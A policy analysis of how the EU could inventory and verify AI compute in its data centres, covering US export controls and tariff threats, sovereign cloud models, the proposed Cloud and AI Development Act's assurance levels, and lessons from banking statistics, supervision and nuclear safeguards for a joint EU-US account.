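That argument is weak for an inventory. An inspector who counts servers, reads serial numbers and checks an electricity meter learns nothing about how to make an H100. Even for technical secrets, the November 2026 rule requires licences to share technology related to the chips with listed countries, few if any of which are EU members. Showing a chip's design documents to a French official would therefore probably not need a licence on those grounds, though other controls might apply to particular documents.

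More intrusive checks could cause problems because inspectors may need firmware code to test a chip's security features, or circuit diagrams to attach sensors. The inspectors' nationality would then matter. If the EU account supported a treaty that included China, Chinese experts would want to examine the evidence, and the company would need an American licence to show them controlled technology. The EU could easily share serial numbers and totals with China, but it might have to ask China to trust European inspectors about the rest, which China would have little reason to do.

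Inspectors might also need a model's weights to rerun a declared job. In November 2026, BIS removed the specific control that the Diffusion Rule had placed on the weights of the largest closed models. But the US government can still restrict a particular model at short notice. According to ICLE, a US export-control directive on 12 June 2026 forced Anthropic to cut off all non-US users, including those in allied countries, from its two most advanced models overnight. A similar order could stop European inspectors halfway through a check.

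To prevent companies from using export controls as a general excuse, an EU rule could require them to identify the exact item they can't show, cite the US provision that prevents them from showing it, and apply for a licence. Inspectors could examine everything else while the application is pending.

### Threats of tariffs and chip restrictions

On 25 August 2025, four days after the joint trade statement, President Trump threatened additional tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips against countries that did not remove their digital taxes or regulations. A duty on American cloud companies to report their accelerators and customers would be a digital regulation, although the threat wasn't aimed at an account of compute.

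The EU kept enforcing its rules. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. In December it fined the social media company X €120 million. The US trade representative then named European companies, including SAP and the French AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. The Commission still proposed CADA in June 2026, with provisions that could exclude American providers from sensitive public contracts.

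By November 2026, the US had not carried out its threat to broadly restrict chip exports to Europe, since its new export rule let most European buyers get chips without a licence. The threats may still have discouraged the Commission from proposing some measures. In November 2025 it proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, but European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure may not have been the reason.

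A chip restriction would be quicker to impose than some tariffs. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs didn't authorise them, and other trade laws often require an investigation first. BIS can change its export rules much faster. The November rule took effect the day it was published, and the public could comment only afterwards.

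A US ban on chip exports to Europe would hurt the American companies that run much of the EU's commercial AI compute, unless Washington exempted them. The November rule includes such an exemption for Malaysia, Brazil and the three other newly listed countries, where companies with an American head office or parent can generally receive chips without a licence if the supplier reports the transaction to BIS. The same design in Europe would restrict Nscale and OVHcloud but let Microsoft keep building. It would also increase the American share of European compute and give Washington an inventory of the new chips.

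Under a US export ban, European operators could keep using the accelerators they had, so the damage would build up over several years. If they owned 800,000 and replaced a quarter each year, they would need 200,000 new ones a year to maintain that number. A two-year ban would leave half their accelerators overdue for replacement while their American competitors installed newer ones.

### Europe's own leverage

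The EU also has ways to put pressure on Washington. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in roughly €43 billion from the European cloud market in 2024, and they would not readily give up that revenue to avoid providing a list of serial numbers. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since the end of 2023, also allows it to restrict trade, services and access to public contracts when a foreign government uses economic pressure to change EU policy.

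*RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) argues that the EU should build another source of leverage. Shamir and Negele think the EU cannot make every part of the AI supply chain itself, because it depends on foreign chip manufacturers. They say it should aim for "strategic indispensability" by hosting so much important AI infrastructure that other countries need its cooperation. The EU could then use this leverage to negotiate access to advanced chips and AI models.

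The EU had an estimated 4.8% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, compared with 74.4% for the United States. The underlying data cover only 10% to 20% of such machines and over-represent government ones, so the EU's true share is uncertain. In RAND Europe's proposal, Shamir and Negele suggest a target of, for example, 15% of global AI compute by 2030. If global capacity doubled every year for five years, the EU would need about 100 times its March 2025 capacity to reach 15%.

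One proposal is to create special zones where large data centres would get approval within a fixed period, such as 120 days, and strong protection against spies and saboteurs. Better security might also persuade Washington to allow more chip exports. The Diffusion Rule gives this some support, because approved companies had to meet strict security standards to get larger quantities of chips.

ICLE makes a similar case. It expects demand for compute to exceed even the American supply, so US companies would lose a great deal if their government cut off Europe after they had built many data centres there. On this view, the American-run sites that make an EU account difficult also help protect the EU from retaliation. For example, the more Microsoft commits to Sines, the more reason it has to oppose a chip ban that would affect Portugal.

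Both arguments are weak on timing, because Europe would need large numbers of American chips to build this leverage, and Washington could restrict them before Europe became indispensable. Connecting new data centres to the grid may take another 3 to 10 years, according to Commission figures cited by ICLE. An exemption for American companies would also remove much of their reason to object.

The EU's best-known chokepoint is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But ICLE points out that ASML gets its light sources from San Diego and that the US foreign direct product rule already covers its sales. Withholding the machines would also reduce the future supply of accelerators that Europe wants to buy.

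CADA could deter US chip restrictions by penalising American cloud providers for them. A provider under foreign control could supply cloud services at the second-highest level of assurance only if it came from a country that the Commission recognises and that has no measures impeding the supply of state-of-the-art technology. ICLE argues that existing US export controls could already disqualify American providers, which would be odd when the EU is joining Pax Silica. Excluding them already would also weaken the deterrent, because Washington would have less to lose from further restrictions.

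Export controls mostly distort the use account, because they give Chinese-owned customers and their suppliers a reason to lie about who is renting the machines. The EU can reduce that problem by checking who owns large customers and tracing their payments. The controls affect the inventory much less, because inspectors can still count the chips.

The threats work differently because they could stop the EU from passing a reporting law at all. A simple count of accelerators that applied equally to European and American operators would give Washington little reason to retaliate. The risk of retaliation is greater for an account of use, which would show a foreign authority how American companies and their customers use their most valuable machines. If the EU expects retaliation, it may require operators to report only the count.

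## Would European operation of the data centres solve the problem?

An EU office would depend less on a US head office if the company running the machines, and the staff who could read its usage records, were in Europe. Several providers sell roughly this arrangement as a "sovereign cloud", a term for any cloud service designed to limit foreign legal or operational control. As Journal du Net's *Comparatif : que valent les clouds dits souverains des hyperscalers ?* (2026) points out, American providers use the same vocabulary for very different arrangements. Customers mostly want to know whether the US government could read their files or switch off their service, whereas an account of compute depends more on who holds the machines, the usage records and the control plane.

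### Four ways to run a data centre in Europe

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first site in the German state of Brandenburg. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* describes a new German parent company and three German subsidiaries, led by EU citizens. According to AWS, the subsidiaries own the infrastructure and employ EU residents to run it. Briefly's *AWS flips switch on Euro cloud as sovereignty fears mount* reports that AWS says the billing and usage metering systems are in the EU too, which matters more for an account of compute. Inspectors who could not get a customer list from the local staff in Dublin might get one in Brandenburg.

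The service also makes some work easier to locate. AWS began offering Google's Gemma 4 models on it in September 2026. *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026) reported that user requests to these models run only in Brandenburg, because the sovereign cloud doesn't offer the function that spreads requests across regions worldwide. A customer could still divide a training run between the sovereign cloud and another provider.

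Amazon remains the owner. The shareholders of a German limited company can instruct its managing directors, but the directors must not follow an instruction to break the law. If EU law required monthly usage reports, the German directors would have good grounds to refuse a request from Amazon to withhold them. Amazon could still replace the directors or change the software that counts machine hours. A US court could also order Amazon under the CLOUD Act to produce the records if it found that the parent company controlled them.

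A European company can instead run American software itself. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software in France. Orange and the consultancy Capgemini set up Bleu to do the same with Microsoft's software, and the German software company SAP owns Delos, which it created to run Microsoft's software for German public bodies. The European operator has the machines and the logs, while Google or Microsoft supplies the updates. If the updates stopped, the meter would keep counting, but the service would gradually become less secure.

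S3NS and Bleu took this form largely because of SecNumCloud, a security qualification that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI awards. Under its 2022 rules, the provider must have its head office in the EU. No single shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. They also may not have a veto or appoint most of the board. These limits apply to the provider's owners, not to the companies that write its software, so a French company running Google's code can qualify, as S3NS did in December 2025.

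Other European providers run their own platforms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud* that Airbus is moving 70 critical applications to the French provider Scaleway to shield sensitive data from US law. Scaleway keeps its own usage records and runs its own control plane, but like other European providers, it still depends on American-designed accelerators.

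Foreign courts can also demand data from European-owned providers. ICLE describes *King v. OVH*, in which an Ontario court ordered the French company OVH to produce subscriber data from servers in France and other countries, reasoning that OVH had a "virtual presence" in Canada. OVH has appealed. A use account would contain much the same kind of data, but an order like this gives Canada only a copy, and European inspectors could still read the original at OVH.

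The EU also plans to support AI gigafactories, sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, through public-private partnerships. These sites could produce unusually good usage records, at least for the publicly funded share of the machines, because researchers and companies would normally have to apply for time and explain how they would use it. If the private partners sold the remaining capacity commercially, their records might be no better than any other cloud company's. CADA would also have the Union proportionally match the computing resources that member states commit to designated frontier AI projects, which would require officials to measure those resources.

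EU law and the host country's law apply to all four arrangements. The table shows what differs.

| Arrangement | Machines | Usage records | Control plane | Foreign law with a hold on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company's European subsidiary (AWS European Sovereign Cloud) | Amazon's German subsidiaries | Kept in the EU by the subsidiaries | EU residents run Amazon's software | US law, through the parent company |
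| European operator with licensed US software (S3NS, Bleu, Delos) | European operator | European operator | European staff run US software | US law, through the software supplier and the chips |
| European provider with US chips (Scaleway, OVHcloud) | European provider | European provider | European provider | US export rules, and the law of countries where it does business |
| AI gigafactory | Public-private consortium | Consortium, and the body that allocates public time | Depends on the consortium's suppliers | US export rules, and possibly the law of a partner's home country |

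Even a European provider's complete records can reveal very little about who uses its machines if it rents them to a hyperscaler, as many large neoclouds do. If a provider rented 20,000 accelerators to Microsoft for a year, its log would show one customer and 175 million accelerator-hours, and only Microsoft would know who had used the accelerators.

### CADA's four assurance levels

CADA would define four "Union assurance levels" for the cloud services that public bodies buy. The criteria for these levels are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). According to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026), the definition of a cloud service includes AI systems that a provider hosts remotely.

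| Level | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? | Main conditions | Who assesses the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Provider established in the EU; infrastructure and customer data there unless the public body asks otherwise | The provider |
| 2 | Yes, if it prevents foreign access to data, foreign disruption and forced compliance with foreign sanctions | Staff and technical support also in the EU | Independent auditor |
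| 3 | Only from a country the Commission has approved | Staff are EU citizens | Independent auditor |
| 4 | No | No foreign control over the software's development; strictest cybersecurity certificate | Independent auditor |

A national authority must recognise the service at every level, except that small and medium-sized companies get automatic recognition at level 1. For levels 2 to 4, the provider chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have audited the provider under CADA in the previous ten years, and its fee can't depend on the result. The same auditor or a different one then reviews the service every year.

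The ownership test for levels 3 and 4 is broader than SecNumCloud's and less predictable. CADA sets no maximum foreign shareholding. Auditors would identify everyone with at least 5% of the capital or votes, then look for control through vetoes, board appointments, loans and long-term contracts. A neocloud with no American shareholders could fail if an American lender or customer had as much influence over its management as an owner would.

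CADA also relies on an EU cybersecurity certificate for cloud services that doesn't exist yet. ICLE reports that work on it has been stalled since December 2020, largely because governments disagreed over similar sovereignty rules. National certificates would be used instead where they exist. If SecNumCloud's ownership limits applied, an American provider might therefore find level 2 harder to reach from France than from a country without a national scheme.

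Article 18 sets the conditions for approving a foreign country for level 3. The Commission must have recognised the country's protection of personal data as adequate. The country must not be able to use its control of providers to obtain non-personal data in ways that conflict with the EU's Data Act. It must have no measures that could force providers to disrupt a service or apply sanctions the EU doesn't accept, and it must not impede the supply of advanced technology. It must also keep its cloud market open to European providers and give them equivalent access to public contracts.

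The United States would have difficulty meeting all of these conditions. Besides chip export controls, ICLE cites the CLOUD Act and FISA as obstacles to meeting the data condition, and US sanctions as an obstacle to meeting the rule against disruption. The Commission would have some discretion in interpreting the conditions, and could approve the United States after CADA became law. But it would have to withdraw approval if a country stopped meeting them, so a change in US policy could cause a provider to lose its level 3 status.

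### What the audits would add to an account

The Commission wrote these levels to protect public bodies' data and keep their services running, but some of the evidence for them would also suit an inventory well. Auditors should ask for the street address of every data centre involved, an asset register, records identifying each server and its location, purchase invoices and delivery notes. Inspectors in Dublin would want much the same documents. For levels 2 to 4, the provider must also send the national authority everything it gave the auditor. Before recognising a service, that authority must share the evidence with its counterparts in the other member states, which have 60 days to object.

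Several governments could therefore receive a list of an American provider's machines without any new law on compute. But the list would cover only the service under audit. If a provider used 5,000 servers for a government service and another 50,000 for private customers in the same building, it could leave out the 50,000 and still pass. The auditor has to confirm that the listed machines are in the EU, and can do so without searching for unlisted ones.

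The annex excludes hardware from the criteria but requires auditors to check where the hardware is. The exclusion presumably concerns who makes the chips. In that case, an auditor would have no particular reason to record how many accelerators a server contained, if any, and might accept an asset register that gave only server numbers.

CADA could do more for a use account. At every level, customer data generally has to stay in the EU, including metadata and telemetry such as who used a service and when. From level 2, staff and technical support must also be in the EU. These rules would bring together the records and the people who understand them, which the inspectors in Dublin lacked. But "customer" here means a public body, so the provider could keep an AI developer's usage records in Virginia.

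Some of the confidentiality rules would even hinder an EU account of AI compute. Providers have to show that they pass data only to subcontractors involved in the service and to recipients the public body has expressly authorised. A law creating a compute register would need to expressly allow providers to report to it, or a ministry could object when its provider declared its machine hours.

Technical measures that protect data from the US government can also limit what EU inspectors can check. ICLE recommends encryption keys that only the customer holds, and AWS says its operators can't see users' prompts to Gemma 4 or the model's responses. The provider could still count accelerator-hours, but inspectors who wanted to rerun a job would need the customer's help.

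An audit might not identify the company that runs the machines. In *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy*, CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, describes a loophole through which a European intermediary could hold the contract, pass the ownership test and resell the service of a foreign-controlled subcontractor that had no direct access to sensitive data. An account based on CADA's public list of recognised services would then attribute the subcontractor's compute to the intermediary.

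### The dispute over sovereignty requirements

The European Commission argues in CADA's preamble that the tailored services of cloud providers do not solve the main problem, because foreign laws still apply to the provider and a foreign government could still have the service disrupted. This is a reasonable concern about Amazon's German companies, whose parent must obey US courts. But it does not fit well with level 2, which a foreign-controlled provider can reach by showing that it has prevented both the reach of foreign laws and disruption by a foreign government. If auditors accept Amazon's separation of its European business as proof, the Commission will have certified the kind of service it criticises, but if they demand proof that no US order could ever succeed, American providers may be unable to get beyond level 1.

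CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the plan discriminatory because it would exclude trusted companies based on where they are headquartered and how they are organised (*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters, 2026). It also says that no major technology-producing nation, including the EU itself, meets Article 18's conditions. This point has some merit, since the EU has its own sanctions and export controls. CCIA also claims that non-EU vendors would be unable to meet the sovereignty levels by default, but this is overstated because levels 1 and 2 are open to them. Its objection to nationality rules is much stronger at levels 3 and 4.

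ICLE accepts the aim of reducing dependence but thinks no major AI cloud can be free of foreign legal pressure. To be free of it, a provider could have no foreign customers, subsidiaries, bank accounts or essential suppliers, and even then another government could detain a travelling employee. ICLE would replace the ownership and citizenship tests with technical safeguards, staff vetting and plans for moving to another provider. It would also distinguish allies from adversaries rather than EU companies from non-EU ones.

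The *OVH* case supports ICLE's view that European ownership can't guarantee confidentiality. It is a weaker objection to European operation as a way to keep an account of AI compute, because that requires only that the EU can get the records, even if Canada can get them too. European ownership helps the EU get them because no foreign parent can order the company to withhold them. ICLE concedes that EU ownership protects against a parent company telling its subsidiary to stop or degrade a service, though it considers this a narrow part of the risk.

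Irion (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint to CCIA's in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso for the European think tank Open Future. Irion expects CADA to preserve the status quo. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 without a full risk assessment, and level 2 would still admit sovereign clouds that involve American hyperscalers. The report also criticises the exclusion of hardware and recommends assessing critical components and their supply chains. That change could help an inventory considerably if auditors had to list the accelerators behind each service by maker and model.

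European industry is divided over the strictest rules. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, welcomes CADA but asks for sovereignty requirements that are "ambitious but proportionate". Some of its members have a commercial interest in arrangements that use American software. Orange, for example, co-owns Bleu, which couldn't reach level 4 while Microsoft controlled the software's development.

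### How much compute would move?

CADA would probably move little of the compute that matters most to an account of AI. ICLE cites a Commission estimate that only about 10% of public-sector uses would need level 3 or 4. Irion's figure of 70% for level 1 leaves about 20% at level 2. Foreign-controlled providers could therefore compete for about 90% of public-sector uses, although these percentages are shares of uses, not of computing.

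Suppose the EU has 2 million accelerators, of which US companies run 1.2 million and European operators run the rest. Suppose also that public bodies use 15% of the American-run machines, or 180,000. Moving a tenth of those to European operators would raise the European-run share from 40% to 40.9%. Moving half would raise it to only 44.5%.

Governments would have a year after CADA entered into force to assess their risks, then up to another year to move any service that needed a higher level. They could make an exception if no adequate alternative existed or the cost was disproportionate. ICLE expects this exception to matter most for frontier AI, where the leading models are American. A ministry might move its email and case files to a French provider but keep using an American model on American-run machines.

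Private demand could make a larger difference. The Commission could extend risk assessments and protective measures to private companies in critical sectors, and Airbus is already moving applications even though no such rule requires it. But business applications probably use few accelerators compared with training a large model. AI developers choose providers mainly on the price and supply of chips, and CADA gives them no direct reason to leave a hyperscaler.

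Where compute did move to a European operator with complete local records, that operator could answer questions without asking a foreign head office, and national courts could enforce its duties, as with the managers of the nuclear fuel factory in Västerås. Its records would still need checking, because a French company may be as keen as an American one to protect a valuable customer. Inspectors who doubted the machine hours recorded for last month would be no more able to verify them than inspectors at a US-owned data centre in Dublin.

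The EU could get many of the same benefits without changing who owns or runs the machines. Besides copies of usage logs, it could require every large operator to keep its metering systems, and staff who can explain them, inside the EU for all customers. AWS says it already keeps those systems in the EU for its sovereign cloud, so this is technically feasible, though separating the billing systems of existing cloud regions might be expensive. In the example above, this rule would cover all 1.2 million American-run accelerators, compared with the 18,000 that would move under CADA.

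## Could the EU and the United States keep the account together?

Even if providers kept their metering systems in Europe, American companies would still write the software that counts the hours. The US government has authority over those companies, so it could help with the records that EU inspectors can't check. In a joint account, EU inspectors would count the machines and read the electricity meters, an American agency would collect usage records from the companies' head offices, and a joint team would compare the results.

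### A shared balance for one site

Suppose the two governments tried this for 30 days at the Dublin site with 70,000 accelerators.

| Entry | Supplied by | Accelerator-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Available from 70,000 accelerators | EU | 50.4 |
| Rented to customers | US | 33.0 |
| Used by the provider itself | US | 9.0 |
| Idle or under repair | US | 6.0 |
| Unexplained | Joint team | 2.4 |

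The missing 2.4 million hours might be a billing error, but at 40% utilisation they would be enough for about 3.5×10^24 FLOP. Three months with the same gap could therefore hide a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Neither government could find this gap alone, because the EU would have only the first line and the United States would have to rely on the company's own report of the number of machines.

The American side could most easily hide who the work was for. If an intelligence agency rented 3 million hours through a front company, the table would still balance. Relabelling hours as idle would be riskier, because the EU could check the electricity meter. If the provider moved the missing 2.4 million hours into the idle line, the gap would disappear, but the machines would have used as much as 3.4 gigawatt-hours, about 5% of the most the site could use in a month.

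The EU could hide machines, for example by leaving out a defence ministry's cluster or undercounting a favoured European company's. The United States could compare the EU's count with the sales records of Nvidia and other suppliers. US officials would also worry that European officials might pass American companies' customer lists to those companies' rivals. The American agency could reduce that risk by replacing each customer's name with a code number and revealing the name only when the joint team had a specific question.

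Like the arrangement for American uranium in Europe, a joint account would last only if each side needed the other's figures. European inspections would be useful to the United States because they could find chips diverted to buyers restricted by US export controls. But neither side has a law that would produce its share of the figures. The EU has no register of accelerators, and the United States abandoned its planned inventory in 2025.

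### How bank statistics handle location and nationality

Statisticians have dealt with a similar problem in banking for decades. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, collects figures on international banking in two ways. Its *Residence and nationality in international financial statistics* (2024) explains that a residence view groups offices by the country they are in, while a nationality view groups them by the headquarters that controls them.

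The locational statistics follow the first approach and include lending between offices of the same bank. The consolidated statistics assign each banking group's worldwide business to the country of its head office and leave out lending within the group. Suppose a New York bank lends $100 million to its London subsidiary, which lends the money to a Polish factory. The locational statistics show $200 million of cross-border lending, half from the United States to Britain and half from Britain to Poland. The consolidated statistics show that an American bank has lent $100 million to Poland.

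The choice makes a large difference. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (2026) finds that banks' foreign affiliates, mainly in financial centres, provide over 40% of the world's cross-border bank lending. Over 40% of cross-border bank credit to mainland China comes from Chinese banks' offices outside the mainland, mostly in Hong Kong.

The consolidated statistics began because central banks had very little information about the Caribbean and other offshore centres, where banks expanded in the 1970s. According to the Bank for International Settlements (2019), central banks asked their own banks to combine the offshore offices' figures with those of the head office. An American agency would be making much the same request if it asked Microsoft for the usage records of its machines in Dublin.

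The rules for the consolidated statistics are meant to give each group a single reporter, to avoid double counting. One example in the guidelines is a British parent with a US subsidiary bank that has a branch in the Netherlands. If the parent reports for the whole group, the other two don't report. If the parent is a holding company that banking authorities don't supervise, the US bank reports and includes the Dutch branch. When it isn't clear who the controlling parent is, the Bank for International Settlements helps the authorities in both countries agree. Under older rules from the Bank for International Settlements (2013), a host country could also report figures for offices already covered by a parent elsewhere, but the global totals excluded those figures.

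If a bank's parent is based outside the participating countries, its local office reports to the host country. An EU-US account would need the same rule for Nscale, which is British. The EU would have to collect Nscale's usage records itself, because the United States could not demand them on the basis of nationality.

Cloud companies also resell each other's compute, and a rule about corporate groups wouldn't stop those hours from being counted twice. If Nscale rented 10,000 accelerators to Microsoft for 30 days, Nscale would report 7.2 million hours sold to Microsoft, and Microsoft might report the same hours as sold to its own customers. Bank statistics handle lending between unrelated banks by recording whether each borrower is a bank. Compute reports could likewise record whether each customer is a provider, so the joint team could leave hours sold to providers out of the total.

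Comparing two countries' reports doesn't always show which one is right. *Using mirror data to track international banking* (Pradhan and Silva, 2019) compared the loans that banks in one country reported making to banks in another with the borrowing country's figures. The figures matched well in total but less well for individual countries, partly because some banks were outside the reporting system. A joint compute account should therefore compare records site by site. If the records omitted 2 million hours in Dublin and wrongly added 2 million in Frankfurt, the errors would cancel out in the EU total.

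The published banking figures are national totals, which would not help find a suspicious site. The Bank for International Settlements also runs the International Data Hub, which has held confidential data on large financial institutions since 2013. Its regular reports go only to designated staff at the supervisors in those institutions' home countries. For American cloud companies, the same rule would give the data to the United States and exclude the EU, which would have to insist on equal access as the host.

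### What happened when supervisors shared a bank

Bank supervisors also need to know whether a bank's figures are true. The home supervisor, in the country of the head office, is responsible for the whole group, while a host supervisor oversees the offices in its own country. According to Basel guidance published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the host can tell the home supervisor about local risks and learn from it about the state of the whole bank. For large banks, the authorities often form a "supervisory college", which the BIS defines as a set of ongoing relationships covering any contact among supervisors, from meetings to emails. One of the 29 principles in the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024) also covers home-host relations.

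Cooperation of this kind failed badly at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). The bank had its holding company in Luxembourg, its main banking subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its business in London. Luxembourg couldn't supervise a bank with offices all over the world, so in 1988 it formed a college of supervisors with Britain, Spain and Switzerland. Meanwhile, BCCI's managers were hiding losses with fictitious loans, many on the Cayman books. Regulators closed the bank in July 1991, when it owed creditors more than £10 billion, according to Leighton's *Rounding up the black sheep*.

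Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official British inquiry, mainly blamed the people who committed the fraud. But in the extracts printed by The Independent, he also criticised the Bank of England for relying too heavily on BCCI's auditors in the later stages. He wrote that supervision was a duty the Bank could not delegate.

A joint compute account could fail in a similar way. EU inspectors might count the chips and assume that the Americans had checked the logs, when the American agency had only accepted a certificate from the provider's auditor. To prevent this, the joint team should trace some jobs from the rack to the bill to the customer. If 1% of the job records were false, a random sample of 300 would probably include at least one, but the team would still need evidence from the customer or the machines to recognise it.

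In 1992, after BCCI's collapse, the Basel Committee agreed on minimum standards under which a host country could refuse to admit a bank whose home authority didn't supervise it properly. The United States later threatened China with a similar exclusion.

### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit files

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including firms abroad. Congress created it in 2002 after the Enron scandal. For years China didn't let the board inspect audit firms on the mainland or read their working papers, arguing that the papers might contain state secrets and that foreign inspections infringed Chinese sovereignty. A 2013 agreement on sharing documents for investigations did not solve the problem.

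In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted that it had fabricated hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the US securities regulator to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. More than 200 Chinese companies were at risk of a ban.

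The two countries signed an agreement on 26 August 2022 that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the auditors. More than 30 of its staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, and in December the board announced that it had obtained full access. In May 2023 it published its first results, which showed serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined.

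China still kept some files out of reach. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A government under pressure to open its companies' records may first withdraw the most sensitive companies. Similarly, the US government could move its own computing work out of European data centres, which would leave a smaller but more complete account.

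The threat probably worked because the ban was automatic, had a deadline and would have hurt Chinese companies far more than American exchanges. The EU would find these conditions harder to reproduce, because expelling an American provider would also hurt its European customers and might provoke a ban on chip exports. The EU could more credibly threaten to stop a provider from adding accelerators in the EU if its home government had blocked usage reports for two years. Existing customers would keep their service, while the provider would gradually lose business to its competitors.

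DORA lets EU financial supervisors inspect a cloud company's premises abroad only if the foreign government doesn't object. The PCAOB case would also make it awkward for the US government to object on principle, after insisting that its own inspectors be allowed to read auditors' files in China.

### The state of talks between Brussels and Washington

The closest existing negotiation concerns electronic evidence for criminal cases. Formal talks began on 26 September 2019, when both sides said they wanted an agreement as quickly as possible (Wahl 2019, *E-Evidence*), but they still don't have one. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), which received financial support from Microsoft, draws on two workshops with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. Participants said the talks had advanced substantially before the US administration changed in 2025 but were now frozen.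 An EU-US meeting of justice and home affairs ministers, planned for late June 2026, disappeared from the EU presidency's public calendar without explanation.

The obstacles appear to be mainly political. Participants thought the remaining technical gaps were manageable, but they described the American demands for Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point in how European governments saw the United States.

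An evidence agreement would do little for a compute account, because it would cover criminal investigations rather than monthly reports. But the existing UK-US agreement shows that a seemingly minor restriction can become important. Participants told DFRLab that authorities use the agreement heavily but have had difficulty with its restrictions on investigating the other country's nationals. A compute agreement with a similar restriction could leave out American AI developers, which probably run many of the largest jobs.

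The EU has gone ahead with its own evidence rules, which took effect on 18 August 2026, as Judge-Raza (2026) notes in *EU e-Evidence*. Many member states were unprepared. In March the Commission had opened proceedings against 22 of them for not reporting that they had fully adopted the accompanying national laws. Ireland, where most of the major foreign technology companies have their EU establishments, passed its law only on 15 July. Irish authorities would also be important to a joint compute account and would need enough staff for the work.

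The US government is meanwhile defending its own access to data. According to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats in a memo of 23 November to raise objections to the CLOUD Act with foreign governments by 19 December. He named CADA among the policies of concern. The EU's Council aims to have CADA adopted in the last quarter of 2027, so American objections could still affect the text.

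The US government does negotiate with the EU when it wants something. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, contrasts the paused evidence talks with the fast-moving talks on sharing biometric data for border security. The US has made such arrangements a condition of visa-free travel, which gives European governments a strong reason to agree.

These talks don't cover a shared compute register. DFRLab recommends continuing the evidence negotiations at a technical level and suggests that groups of member states buy compute together, but it doesn't propose joint reporting. The closest proposals from 2026 are technical designs for verifying AI work, such as the network device that records fingerprints of a data centre's traffic. The EU and the United States could start with something much smaller, such as exchanging the serial numbers of missing chips, which would help both without revealing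 any customer's work.

An established data exchange can end suddenly, as when the Bank for International Settlements stopped receiving data from Russian authorities after 28 February 2022, according to its *Reporting countries* page. If the United States withdrew from a joint account, the EU would still have the machines and its past records, but it would get no new usage figures from American head offices. The EU should therefore keep its own legal power to demand those figures.

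### Would China trust the result?

A joint account might satisfy the EU and the United States but not China. If all three agreed to limit large training runs, China would receive figures on the machines from the EU and figures on their use from the United States. A match would prove only that the two allies' reports were consistent, and China might still suspect the United States of hiding a run and the EU of choosing not to look for it.

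The Soviet Union raised a similar objection to Euratom in the 1960s, during negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It refused to accept Euratom's safeguards in place of international ones because Western European countries would be inspecting themselves. Under an agreement signed in 1973, Euratom retained its system and kept its own accounts, but the International Atomic Energy Agency checked them, partly by taking its own measurements, so the Soviet Union didn't have to trust Euratom's inspectors.

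Outside inspectors could check an inventory of accelerators in much the same way. They would need to choose the sites and racks themselves, at short notice, and search for undeclared buildings. How the accelerators were used is harder to check because a finished computing job leaves nothing to measure.

The parties could at least detect whether a provider had rewritten its records. Each day the provider would calculate a digital fingerprint of its usage log and send it to all three governments. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal what was in the log, but changing any entry would produce a different fingerprint. Months later, inspectors could pick entries at random and check that they belonged to the original log. This wouldn't catch a provider that had entered false figures from the start, so inspectors would also need evidence from the machines.

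Most chips that certify their own work are American designs, so other governments may not trust them as a source for the account. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A government with that suspicion would be unlikely to accept a certificate signed by an Nvidia chip.

Separate sensors would be easier to trust, because engineers can keep them simple and take them apart. Suppose a manufacturer supplied ten identical power sensors and China chose five at random to dismantle, leaving the other five for the data centre. If someone had tampered with two of the ten, China would have a 78% chance of picking at least one. The American company would also want to dismantle a random selection, in case a sensor had been built to steal its secrets.

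China would also need less information than the EU. To check a limit on training, it would need to know whether a large undeclared run had taken place, but not who the provider's customers were. Sensors might eventually show this without American billing records, if they prove as reliable in a public cloud as in small tests.

Inspecting European sites would settle only a small part of any dispute between the United States and China. According to incomplete figures cited by Shamir and Negele, China had 14.1% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, about three times the EU's share but less than a fifth of the US share. China would care most about machines in the United States, where EU inspectors cannot enter data centres. A few data centres in Europe could still be useful places to test the sensors before either country let the other's experts into its own. Even that test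 might require a US export licence for the Chinese experts.
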